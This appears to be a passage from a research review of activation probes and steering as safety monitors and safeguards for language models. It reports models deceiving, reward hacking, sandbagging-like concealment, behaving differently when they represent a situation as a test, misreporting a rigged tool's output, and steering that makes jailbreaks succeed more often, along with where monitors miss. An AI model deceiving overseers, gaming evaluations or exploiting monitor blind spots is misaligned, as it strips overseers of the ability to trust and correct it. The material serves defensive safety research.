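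The study had only 30 to 50 runs per condition, so it could have missed a 20-point reduction in any one of them. Its two judges agreed only moderately about which responses were cheating. The write-up has not been reviewed, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with AI. The study is a reason to test whether a safety probe's direction can also control the behaviour, but it is weak evidence that such directions usually can't.

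### Telling the explanations apart

A failed steering experiment may have used the wrong layer or strength. Trying more settings helps only up to a point. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that strong steering consistently made models repeat themselves when summarising. A setting can also stop working when the model changes, as *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* reports for steering against errors of judgement such as ignoring base rates.

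The explanations in the table can apply together. Liu's results, for example, fit entanglement, nonlinearity and bad timing.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Confound: the direction tracks something that only accompanies the behaviour | When researchers separate the two, steering changes the accompanying property, such as an answer label | The "contradiction" vector of Yuan and Vlachos |
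| Entanglement: the task needs the same direction | Steering spoils as many answers as it corrects, and removing the direction does more damage than removing random ones | Liu's medical questions |
| Nonlinearity: different inputs need different changes | Contrast pairs differ in scattered directions, and an edit that adapts to each activation works where a fixed vector fails | The least steerable behaviours in Braun's tests |
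| Commitment already made: the model has settled on an output | The same push works at an earlier token or layer, or the output's lead is much larger than the push can remove | Phi-4's sign errors, for the size of the lead |
| Wrong layer or strength | A setting chosen on separate data works on new inputs without degrading the text | None here; 29 settings make it less likely for the medical questions |

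## How are directions used to monitor and audit models?

A direction that can't correct a behaviour may still help people detect it. Developers can monitor a model in use with a probe that flags, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack. Before release, researchers can also read the model's activations as part of an audit, a search for behaviour that ordinary tests might miss.

### From token scores to an alarm

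The simplest monitor takes the dot product of each token's activation with a probe's weights, combines the results into one score, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so the monitor adds little computation.

The table uses invented numbers to show three ways to combine the scores. Text A contains a harmful passage. Text B is harmless, but one of its tokens happens to have a high score.

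| Text | Token scores | Average | Highest score | Highest average of two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1, 7, 6, 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 6.5 |
| B | 0.5, 1, 7, 1, 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

With a threshold of 5, the average misses A and the highest score wrongly flags B. Only the average of neighbours classifies both correctly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers these three methods and three others for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe is meant to detect conversations where a mistake could have serious consequences.

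### Why a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms

Harmful conversations are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless ones can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

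90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

If the scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves with the same spread, this monitor has an AUROC of about 0.995. Raising the threshold until the monitor flags only one in 10,000 harmless conversations would cut false alarms to about 100 a day, but the monitor would detect only about 46 of the 100 harmful conversations.

AUROC hides this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no service could use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. It compared the probe with three text classifiers, which are language models that read the conversation and rate how harmful it is. The probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962. But at the strictest setting, it flagged 15 of the harmless requests,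 while one of the classifiers, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, flagged one. The probe also detected more of the harmful requests at that setting (68% against 58%), so their thresholds were not comparable. However, all three classifiers did better than the probe on a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates below 10%.

A cascade can reduce false alarms without a much stricter threshold. A monitor that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more. In the invented example, a second monitor with the same error rates would process only 1% of the conversations, and would keep 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both flag the same harmless requests.

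### Probes that watch for misuse

Google reports using probes in publicly available versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known breach happened, closely resemble them.

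The team trained most of its probes on short inputs and tested them on different kinds of data, including inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model reworded. The last column is the team's overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

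| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Probe chosen by the team | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

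The two linear probes fail on long inputs, as the invented example suggests. In a very long input, a short harmful request barely changes the average. Taking the highest value solves that problem, but a long harmless input has many tokens, and any of them might score high by chance. The team's chosen probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it no longer uses a single direction. It then calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

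Kramár and colleagues' best probe appears to have been nearly as accurate as Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its overall error was 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't support the paper's claim, made at one point, that the probe outperformed every language model tested. A cascade that consulted Flash on about 8% of inputs had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, though the error bars were wide.

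Anthropic also uses a linear probe as the first stage of a cascade. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the probe screens every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It averages its scores over a sliding window of tokens, so a single odd token can't trigger a flag. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate text classifier.

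The team ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, where its decisions didn't affect users. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Even if every flag was wrong, that is about 500 false alarms per million exchanges. The system also used about 40 times less computation than a single text classifier that read every exchange. During 1,700 hours of testing by people who tried to get past it, nobody found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probes and the text classifier made partly different mistakes, which a cascade requires.

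Alfano's team built a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model to monitor long sessions in which a model uses tools. The team divided the sessions into passages, had a language model label over a million of them as harmful or harmless, and trained the probe on those labels. The team also gave the probe a running memory, so that earlier messages can affect the current token's score.

On new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 83.3% for a similar probe without memory and 72.7% for Kimi K3. The team had set each threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate dataset. The comparison with Kimi K3 favours the probe, because the test labels came from the same process as the probe's training labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. Probes trained on one label per session, instead of labels for individual passages, were slightly better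 at recognising that a session contained harm but much worse at finding where.

The probe's false alarm rate depended on the data. It flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions that the team had generated artificially, 6.9% of those from real use of AI systems, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source. None of the text classifiers flagged more than 0.09% of those coding sessions. An alarm is less useful after the model has helped. In 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came after the first harmful passage, and in another 168 there was no alarm.

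Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, while running it on the model's own processors reduced the speed by 4.8%. Alfano and colleagues are considering using the probe's scores as a training signal, but training a model against a monitor may change what the monitor can detect.

### Probes for deception and cheating

A model's misconduct is harder to monitor than a user's request, partly because nobody can be sure which responses are deceptive. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% accurate on the reasoning versions of those larger models.

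Even 90% accuracy would be too low for a monitor that acts alone. A monitor that wrongly flagged 10% of honest responses would raise 100,000 false alarms for every million of them. Boxo and colleagues also used iterative nullspace projection to count the directions that carry information about deception. The count ranged from 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to nearly 100 in two larger models. A monitor could therefore use many different directions, and the necessity check described earlier could help show which of them matter to the behaviour.

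More recent work examines misconduct by AI agents. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model's text doesn't reveal. One of its detectors combines linear probes from six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, to avoid having to pick one. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour.

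Interest in such probes has grown because reading a model's chain of thought is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to focus on monitors that read activations.

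### How an audit found unspoken signs of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. A model may behave better if it represents the situation as a test, and it may never mention this in its output. Researchers could use a probe to look for this representation, but they would need to know in advance what to look for and have examples of it.

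Anthropic's researchers used a more open-ended method when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the team measures by

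variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

A value of 0 means the description is no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the team first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. Without that step, some training runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstruction.

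In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle would replace it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail Kyle, and in one run it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The team then measured how common such descriptions were in 16 evaluations. For each run, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the response and counted the run if any description referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of runs in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 conversations from internal use of Claude's coding tool, both about designing evaluations.

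A run counts if any of its 50 descriptions qualifies, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of runs would count by chance. The comparison with ordinary conversations is therefore more informative than the percentages alone.

### Do other methods support the descriptions?

Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente's team changed things that should affect that representation and checked whether the descriptions changed too.

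In one check, researchers steered the model along a direction computed by subtracting activations for a control prompt from activations for a prompt saying the model was being tested. In all six evaluations they tried, this made descriptions of a test more common, and steering the opposite way made them less common. This shows that the descriptions respond to the direction, but strong steering may be easier to detect than whatever happens in an ordinary run.

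The other check avoided that problem by changing only the prompts. The team had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone in a laboratory. Descriptions of a test became less common or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Because an exam question looks like a test, some descriptions might reflect only the prompt's style rather than a conclusion about the situation. The researchers tried to exclude these by not counting descriptions that mentioned only a task's format.

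Both checks are evidence of whether the level rose or fell, but not of its exact value. In the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model's own text did. The team sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, and even tokens next to the model's written suspicion of a test had descriptions that didn't mention it.

In the audit, the researchers also examined a case in which the model misreported a tool's output. A user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A quite different method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the output, supported the same explanation. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question,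 and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

Individual descriptions are still unreliable. They often include false details, such as the name of a historical source that does not appear in the text. General themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. The method also requires generating about 500 tokens for each activation, so it suits audits better than continuous monitoring.

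To test the method for auditing, the team gave it to an AI agent investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this version to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Using the method's descriptions, the agent could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But descriptions from a later layer didn't mention the scoring system, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer could miss the cause.

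### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

The Jacobian lens, which appeared earlier as a way to interpret neurons, gives auditors a cheaper form of readout. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it. For each layer, the method estimates how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J, then calculates

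word scores = W × normalised (J × activation)

where W is the matrix that turns final activations into word scores. The averaging matters because it picks out concepts that the model could mention in many contexts, whether or not it mentions them in this one. The method gives every word in the model's vocabulary its own direction, and nobody has to collect contrast pairs.

Most of what the model represents lies outside this small set of concepts. When the set is suppressed, the model can still write fluently but does poorly at more complex reasoning, which suggests that it uses these concepts to reason as well as to report.

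In safety tests, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers ablated these representations, the model could show malicious behaviour that it had not otherwise shown. This links the model's representation of a test to its behaviour, which the descriptions of Opus 4.6 couldn't do. A good result on a safety test may therefore depend partly on the model representing it as a test. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick".

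The lens can miss concepts that take more than one token to express, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. So a worrying concept may be present even if no word for it appears in the output.

### Detectors that need no labelled examples

Single neurons can also serve as detectors. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the words that the Jacobian lens associated with each neuron's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when researchers have few examples of a new behaviour they want to detect.

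Neurons also help auditors compare a model before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap used them to help find hidden behaviours that training had added. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. An auditor who only asks such a model questions could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

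Natural language autoencoders offer another way to get a direction without labelled examples, because they can turn text into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team edited the description of one activation to mention a penalty instead of a reward, converted both versions back into activations, and steered along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction. This shows only that the method can work, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

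## How well does steering work as a safeguard?

A monitor can flag a dishonest or harmful response, but it can't make the model give a better one. Steering might, and developers could use it in three ways, each with its own cost:

- Constant steering pushes the activations in every response. It needs no detector, but any loss of quality also affects harmless responses.
- Conditional steering pushes only when a detector fires. Most harmless responses stay as they were, but the model has no protection when the detector misses something.
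- Steering during training pushes the activations while the model learns from new data, and stops before release. The released model runs without any intervention, but developers have to know in advance which trait to guard against.

### Steering every response towards honesty

Glover's scenarios gave models a reason to hide a problem without telling them to lie. To test whether the direction derived from them could restore honesty, Glover ordered the models to keep the problem hidden, then pushed activations towards honesty while they answered. Steering raised the share of honest answers from at most 7% to 77%, 89% and 99% in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and to 88% in Llama 3.3 70B. These figures may be slightly high, because Glover tried several related directions and the best one differed between models.

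An answer could count as honest without being accurate. In one scenario, a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered 4-billion-parameter model admitted the defect, but also told the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and is "unfixable". The steering direction was almost identical to one computed from concealment alone (cosine similarity of at least 0.98), so it probably promotes disclosure more than accuracy.

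Steering also has to be applied at the right strength and in the right layers. In the same small model, a strength of 1.2 worked well, but a strength of 2.0 produced incoherent loops about needing to cover something up. Depending on the model, steering restored honesty at only 3 to 9 layers, although the direction could detect deception at 17 to 60 layers. Glover had a model grade the answers for coherence but reports no tests of general ability.

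The direction may not have to come from deception the model chose for itself. Luikham steered Llama 3.1 70B against deception in cases where it had made something up without being told to. A direction from instructed lies turned 97% of these answers honest, compared with 86% for a direction from uninstructed lies. There were few cases, so the difference may be chance, but instructed lies at least seem usable for steering. Random directions also turned 35% of the answers honest, so some of the effect comes from any disturbance of that size. Steering the other way, by adding the direction from instructed lies, raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100.

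Other attempts have failed. *Rift* (2026) describes a direction that separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but subtracting it from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not restore the truth in any of eight cases. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers steered more than 100 SAE latents with deception-related labels, and the models still lied. Neither result contradicts Glover's. The Qwen model was smaller than any that Glover tested, and the latents in *The Secret Agenda* were rarely active when the models lied, so their automatic labels were probably wrong.

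In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the damage from steering. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the person affected asked about it. Each scenario had two system prompts that differed only in their closing instruction, which was either to report truthfully or to deflect. They trained a linear probe to separate the two kinds of response and used its weights as the honesty direction.

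Llama 3.3 70B responded to 112 new scenarios, and another model scored its honesty out of 100. The average was 93 with the honest system prompt and 24 with the dishonest one. Constant steering raised the average with the dishonest prompt to 75 but lowered the coherence score from 94 to 89. These results required steering the tokens of both the prompt and the response. Steering only the response tokens raised honesty to just 38, so much of the effect may come from changing how the model processes the instruction to deceive.

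Steering severely damaged ordinary answers. When an automatic judge compared steered and unsteered answers to general requests, the steered model won only about 9% of the time. It would have won about half the time if steering did no harm. Scores on a knowledge test and a conversation test also fell, and the model repeated itself more in long conversations.

### Steering only when a detector fires

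Conditional steering uses a gate to determine whether to push an activation along the direction and a rule to set how far. In the worked example, activations average 5 along the direction when the model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" and 0 when it leaves the error. Suppose the gate opens when the value is below the midpoint, 2.5. The table shows how a constant push of 3 and three conditional rules change three activations.

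| Value before steering | Constant push of 3 | Move to the target, 5 | Mirror at 2.5 | Move to the threshold, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The constant push leaves the first activation below the threshold and moves the third, which needed no change, far above the average for correcting runs. All three conditional rules leave the third activation unchanged. Mirroring pushes the second activation only slightly because it was almost at the threshold.

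A gate that switches steering on or off can check the whole prompt or each token. Bruce Lee and colleagues introduced a prompt-level version, conditional activation steering, in 2024. It compares the prompt's activations with a "condition" vector, for example one for harmful requests, and adds a refusal vector only if the two are similar enough.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows the benefit of steering only on prompts that a classifier has labelled unsafe. It compares this with steering on every prompt, in both cases holding one SAE latent at a high value to make the model refuse more.

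| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Knowledge test (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| Constant steering | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Conditional steering | 86% | 9% | 66% | 85% |

The gate kept most of the extra refusals and avoided nearly all the damage. But math exam questions are easy to tell apart from dangerous requests, so the two right-hand columns are weak evidence of how the gate handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

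Later methods change the push or what happens when the gate stays closed. AlphaSteer, which *PatchBench* (2026) describes, replaces the gate with a matrix that calculates the push from the activation itself:

new activation = activation + strength × (matrix × activation)

Training makes the product close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. Suppose harmless activations vary only in their first entry, and malicious ones also have a second entry of about 1. A matrix that multiplies the refusal direction by the second entry would leave harmless prompts unchanged and push a borderline prompt, with a second entry of 0.3, about a third as far as a malicious one. The matrix could still push a harmless prompt towards refusal if the prompt is unlike any in the training data.

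*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses conditional steering for languages with little training data, in which models refuse harmful requests less reliably. If a classifier's score is above a threshold, the method adds a refusal direction computed from widely used languages. Otherwise, it removes the activation's refusal component, which should reduce needless refusals. This removal makes it more dangerous for the classifier to miss a harmful request, because the model also loses whatever tendency it had to refuse.

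How much a gate helps depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know the answer to a trivia question, with and without a gate, at strengths that did equal damage on a reference group of questions. Among the questions that the models had been getting wrong with low confidence, steering with a gate increased the share they declined by 29 percentage points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma. Steering without a gate increased it by 25, 12 and 15 points, respectively.

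Herbster and colleagues applied the gate at each token, using the probe's decision boundary as the threshold. With the dishonest system prompt, moving Llama's activations to a target raised honesty to 77, and mirroring them raised it to 62. Mirroring did much less damage to ordinary answers, which won about 42% of comparisons with unsteered ones, while moving to the target was about as harmful as constant steering. The team traced this harm to the threshold. In Llama, activations from ordinary text often lie near or below the honesty boundary, so the gate triggers steering on text that has nothing to do with lying. Moving to the target then shifts those activations a long way, while mirroring barely shifts the ones near the boundary. Moving to the target did not have this problem in Qwen3.6-27B.

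The same honesty direction also worked in settings unlike the ones it came from. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Llama's honesty rose from 54% to 81% with the target rule and 76% with mirroring. In a version of Among Us, where hidden impostors have to deceive the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and 80% with mirroring. The steered impostors may have lost partly because they played badly, since the target rule damages Llama's general ability. But the other players also won more often with Qwen, whose abilities stayed intact, so honesty probably explains much of the rise.

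Herbster's team also steered a copy of Llama that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. It had lowered the model's MASK score from 56% to 46%, and steering raised the score to 79% with the target rule and 75% with mirroring. The direction came from the model before this training, so developers may not need a new one after every update. But steering for honesty only partly restored good behaviour on other questions. It reduced the share of misaligned responses from 41% to 24% with the target rule and 21% with mirroring, compared with none before the training.

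### Calibrating the gate, and when to do nothing

All these methods need a threshold, and a bad one can make steering worse than leaving the model alone. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, address this with a method called MERA. They train a linear probe to predict the model's error, from 0 to 1, and make the smallest change that brings the prediction down to a threshold:

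push = (threshold − predicted error) / |w|² × w

Here w is the probe's weight vector and |w| is its length. If the predicted error is below the threshold, there is no push. This is the rule in the last column of the earlier table, with the sign reversed because high values are bad here.

MERA then tries ten thresholds on separate questions and keeps the best one only if accuracy rises by more than

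√( ln(2K / δ) / 2N )

where K is the number of thresholds, N the number of questions and δ the accepted risk of being fooled by chance. If no threshold passes, MERA never steers on that task. With ten thresholds and δ at 0.01, accuracy has to rise by 6.2 percentage points if there are 1,000 questions, and by 12.3 if there are 250. The method therefore rejects many small but real improvements.

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They used five tasks and scored each in two ways, for 60 cases in total. By a count of their published scores, MERA improved accuracy in 24 cases, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in 2. Fixed steering vectors lowered accuracy far more on some tasks. Nearly all of MERA's gains came from simple tasks, such as detecting spam, where it removed up to 87% of a model's errors. On exam questions, it helped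 in only 3 of 24 cases.

Even the large gains need checking, because some of the datasets are very unbalanced. On those, a push towards the more common label would raise accuracy without making the model any better at telling the labels apart. MERA also needs questions with known answers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that MERA doesn't directly address open-ended text, where a safeguard against dishonesty would have to work. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that, when reducing toxic text, its own way of adjusting the push preserved more of the models' knowledge than MERA did in most comparisons.

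### Steering during training

Training on new data can change a model's character in unintended ways, as the financial advice did. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Arditi and three co-authors proposed tracking such changes with persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. They computed each vector by contrasting the model's activations when prompted to show the trait with its activations when prompted to suppress it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors can predict and control the personality shifts that narrow training causes.

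A developer could use a persona vector to screen data before training. Suppose the responses in a dataset have an average value of 4 along the sycophancy vector, while the model's own responses to the same prompts average 1. Training teaches the model to imitate the dataset, so the model will probably become more sycophantic.

Persona vectors can also reduce the shift itself through preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training. In the example, fitting the data requires a value of 4, and the model produces 1. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply the missing 3. If steering supplies it instead, training should change the weights less, and the value should return to about 1 when the developer removes the vector.

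In practice, the weights still learn much of the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, training raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores after training with the strongest preventative steering.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
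|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 70% |

The largest coefficient Tang and colleagues used was 3, and a larger one might have worked better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used preventative steering in nine other training setups and got better results with a coefficient of 5 than with 1. Tang and colleagues also trained on data chosen to teach the trait, which is a harder test than ordinary data with a few bad examples.

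The main attraction of preventative steering is that it preserves general ability, and Tang's team confirmed this. MMLU scores varied by no more than about two points as steering strength increased. The effect on refusal was much larger. Training on hallucinations had made the models much more willing to help with harmful requests, and preventative steering reversed most of that. In Qwen2.5 14B, the success rate of attacks on one benchmark fell from 91% to 6%. With sycophancy, the effects were smaller and the results varied by benchmark. The same model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while another test showed a slight improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

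*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered OLMo-3 with persona vectors at five stages of its training and found that they had 3 to 10 times the effect of random or label-shuffled controls. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some traits are much easier to steer than others, and that two steerable traits can interfere when researchers steer both at once, so developers can't treat traits as independent settings.

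### Steering that looks safe until someone attacks the model

Tang's results show that a test of general ability can miss a change in safety. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that an ordinary safety test can miss one too. They steered four models away from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They also included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples so that the models would keep refusing those.

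Goyal and Daumé then tested the models on harmful requests, with and without jailbreak prompts in front of them. The table shows the results before and after steering with a difference in means.

| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
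| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering made jailbreaks work more often on every model, including Gemma, which became more helpful and slightly safer on plain requests. A developer who looked only at helpfulness and plain requests would probably release the steered Gemma model. The other four steering methods also made jailbreaks work more often on every model. One of them removes only the part of the over-refusal direction that is perpendicular to the direction for justified refusal. It did less damage than most, but still lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety on jailbreaks by 25 points.

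The likely reason is that a jailbreak makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one. In Qwen2.5 7B, the activations for harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to those for harmless requests. Steering that makes the model answer harmless-looking requests therefore also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. Conditional steering has the same weakness if its gate uses similar activations, because the gate may not turn steering on for a well-disguised request.

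These experiments pushed models towards answering, so an honesty direction might not have the same effect. But that isn't safe to assume, and Herbster and colleagues left the study of refusal for later work. Developers who steer for any purpose should test the steered model against jailbreaks, including ones they did not use to choose the direction or its strength.

### Would prompting or fine-tuning work better?

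In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues found that simple prompts controlled models better than steering did. In 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues found that steering made models only slightly more honest and that fine-tuning worked better. Herbster and colleagues attribute these weak results to the quality of the training examples and the choice of layer. On MASK, their steering removed about 60% of the dishonesty, compared with 15% in the earlier work. This shows that steering can have more than a weak effect on honesty, but not that it works better than fine-tuning, because the team didn't fine-tune a model for comparison.

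Glover compared steering with a prompt. An added request to answer honestly, even if the truth was inconvenient, produced honest answers in only 1% to 11% of cases, against 77% to 99% with steering. But this request conflicted with an explicit order to hide the problem. Herbster's scores suggest that prompting works better without that conflict. Llama scored 93 for honesty when the system prompt simply asked for it, and at most 77 when steering worked against a dishonest prompt. A developer who controls the system prompt should therefore try asking for honesty first, which also does less damage to ordinary answers than steering. Steering is more useful when someone else writes the prompt, or when the dishonesty comes from the model's training.

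Trained steering methods may compare better with prompting. *AntiPaSTO* trains its intervention on 800 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, without labels for good and bad responses. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it scored 6.9 times as high as prompting on a measure of successful steering. Prompting may have scored low because the model, Gemma 3 1B, is too small to follow instructions well.

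Combining steering with prompting can make a model much less accurate on questions it should answer. *Dr. No* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and should decline the unanswerable ones. On one dataset, a prompt that encouraged the model to decline raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 54% to 68%, and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 81% to 76%. Adding steering raised the share declined to 91%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions to 44%.

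Prompts can also replace preventative steering. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training and leave it out afterwards. As with a persona vector, the idea is that the prompt already produces the trait during training, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that inoculation prompting reduced unwanted changes in character without eliminating them, and preserved about as much ability as ordinary fine-tuning. Training methods that penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour prevented the changes more effectively, but they needed more tuning or sacrificed some ability. Inoculation prompting is easier to try first than preventative steering because it doesn't require access to activations or a choice of layer.
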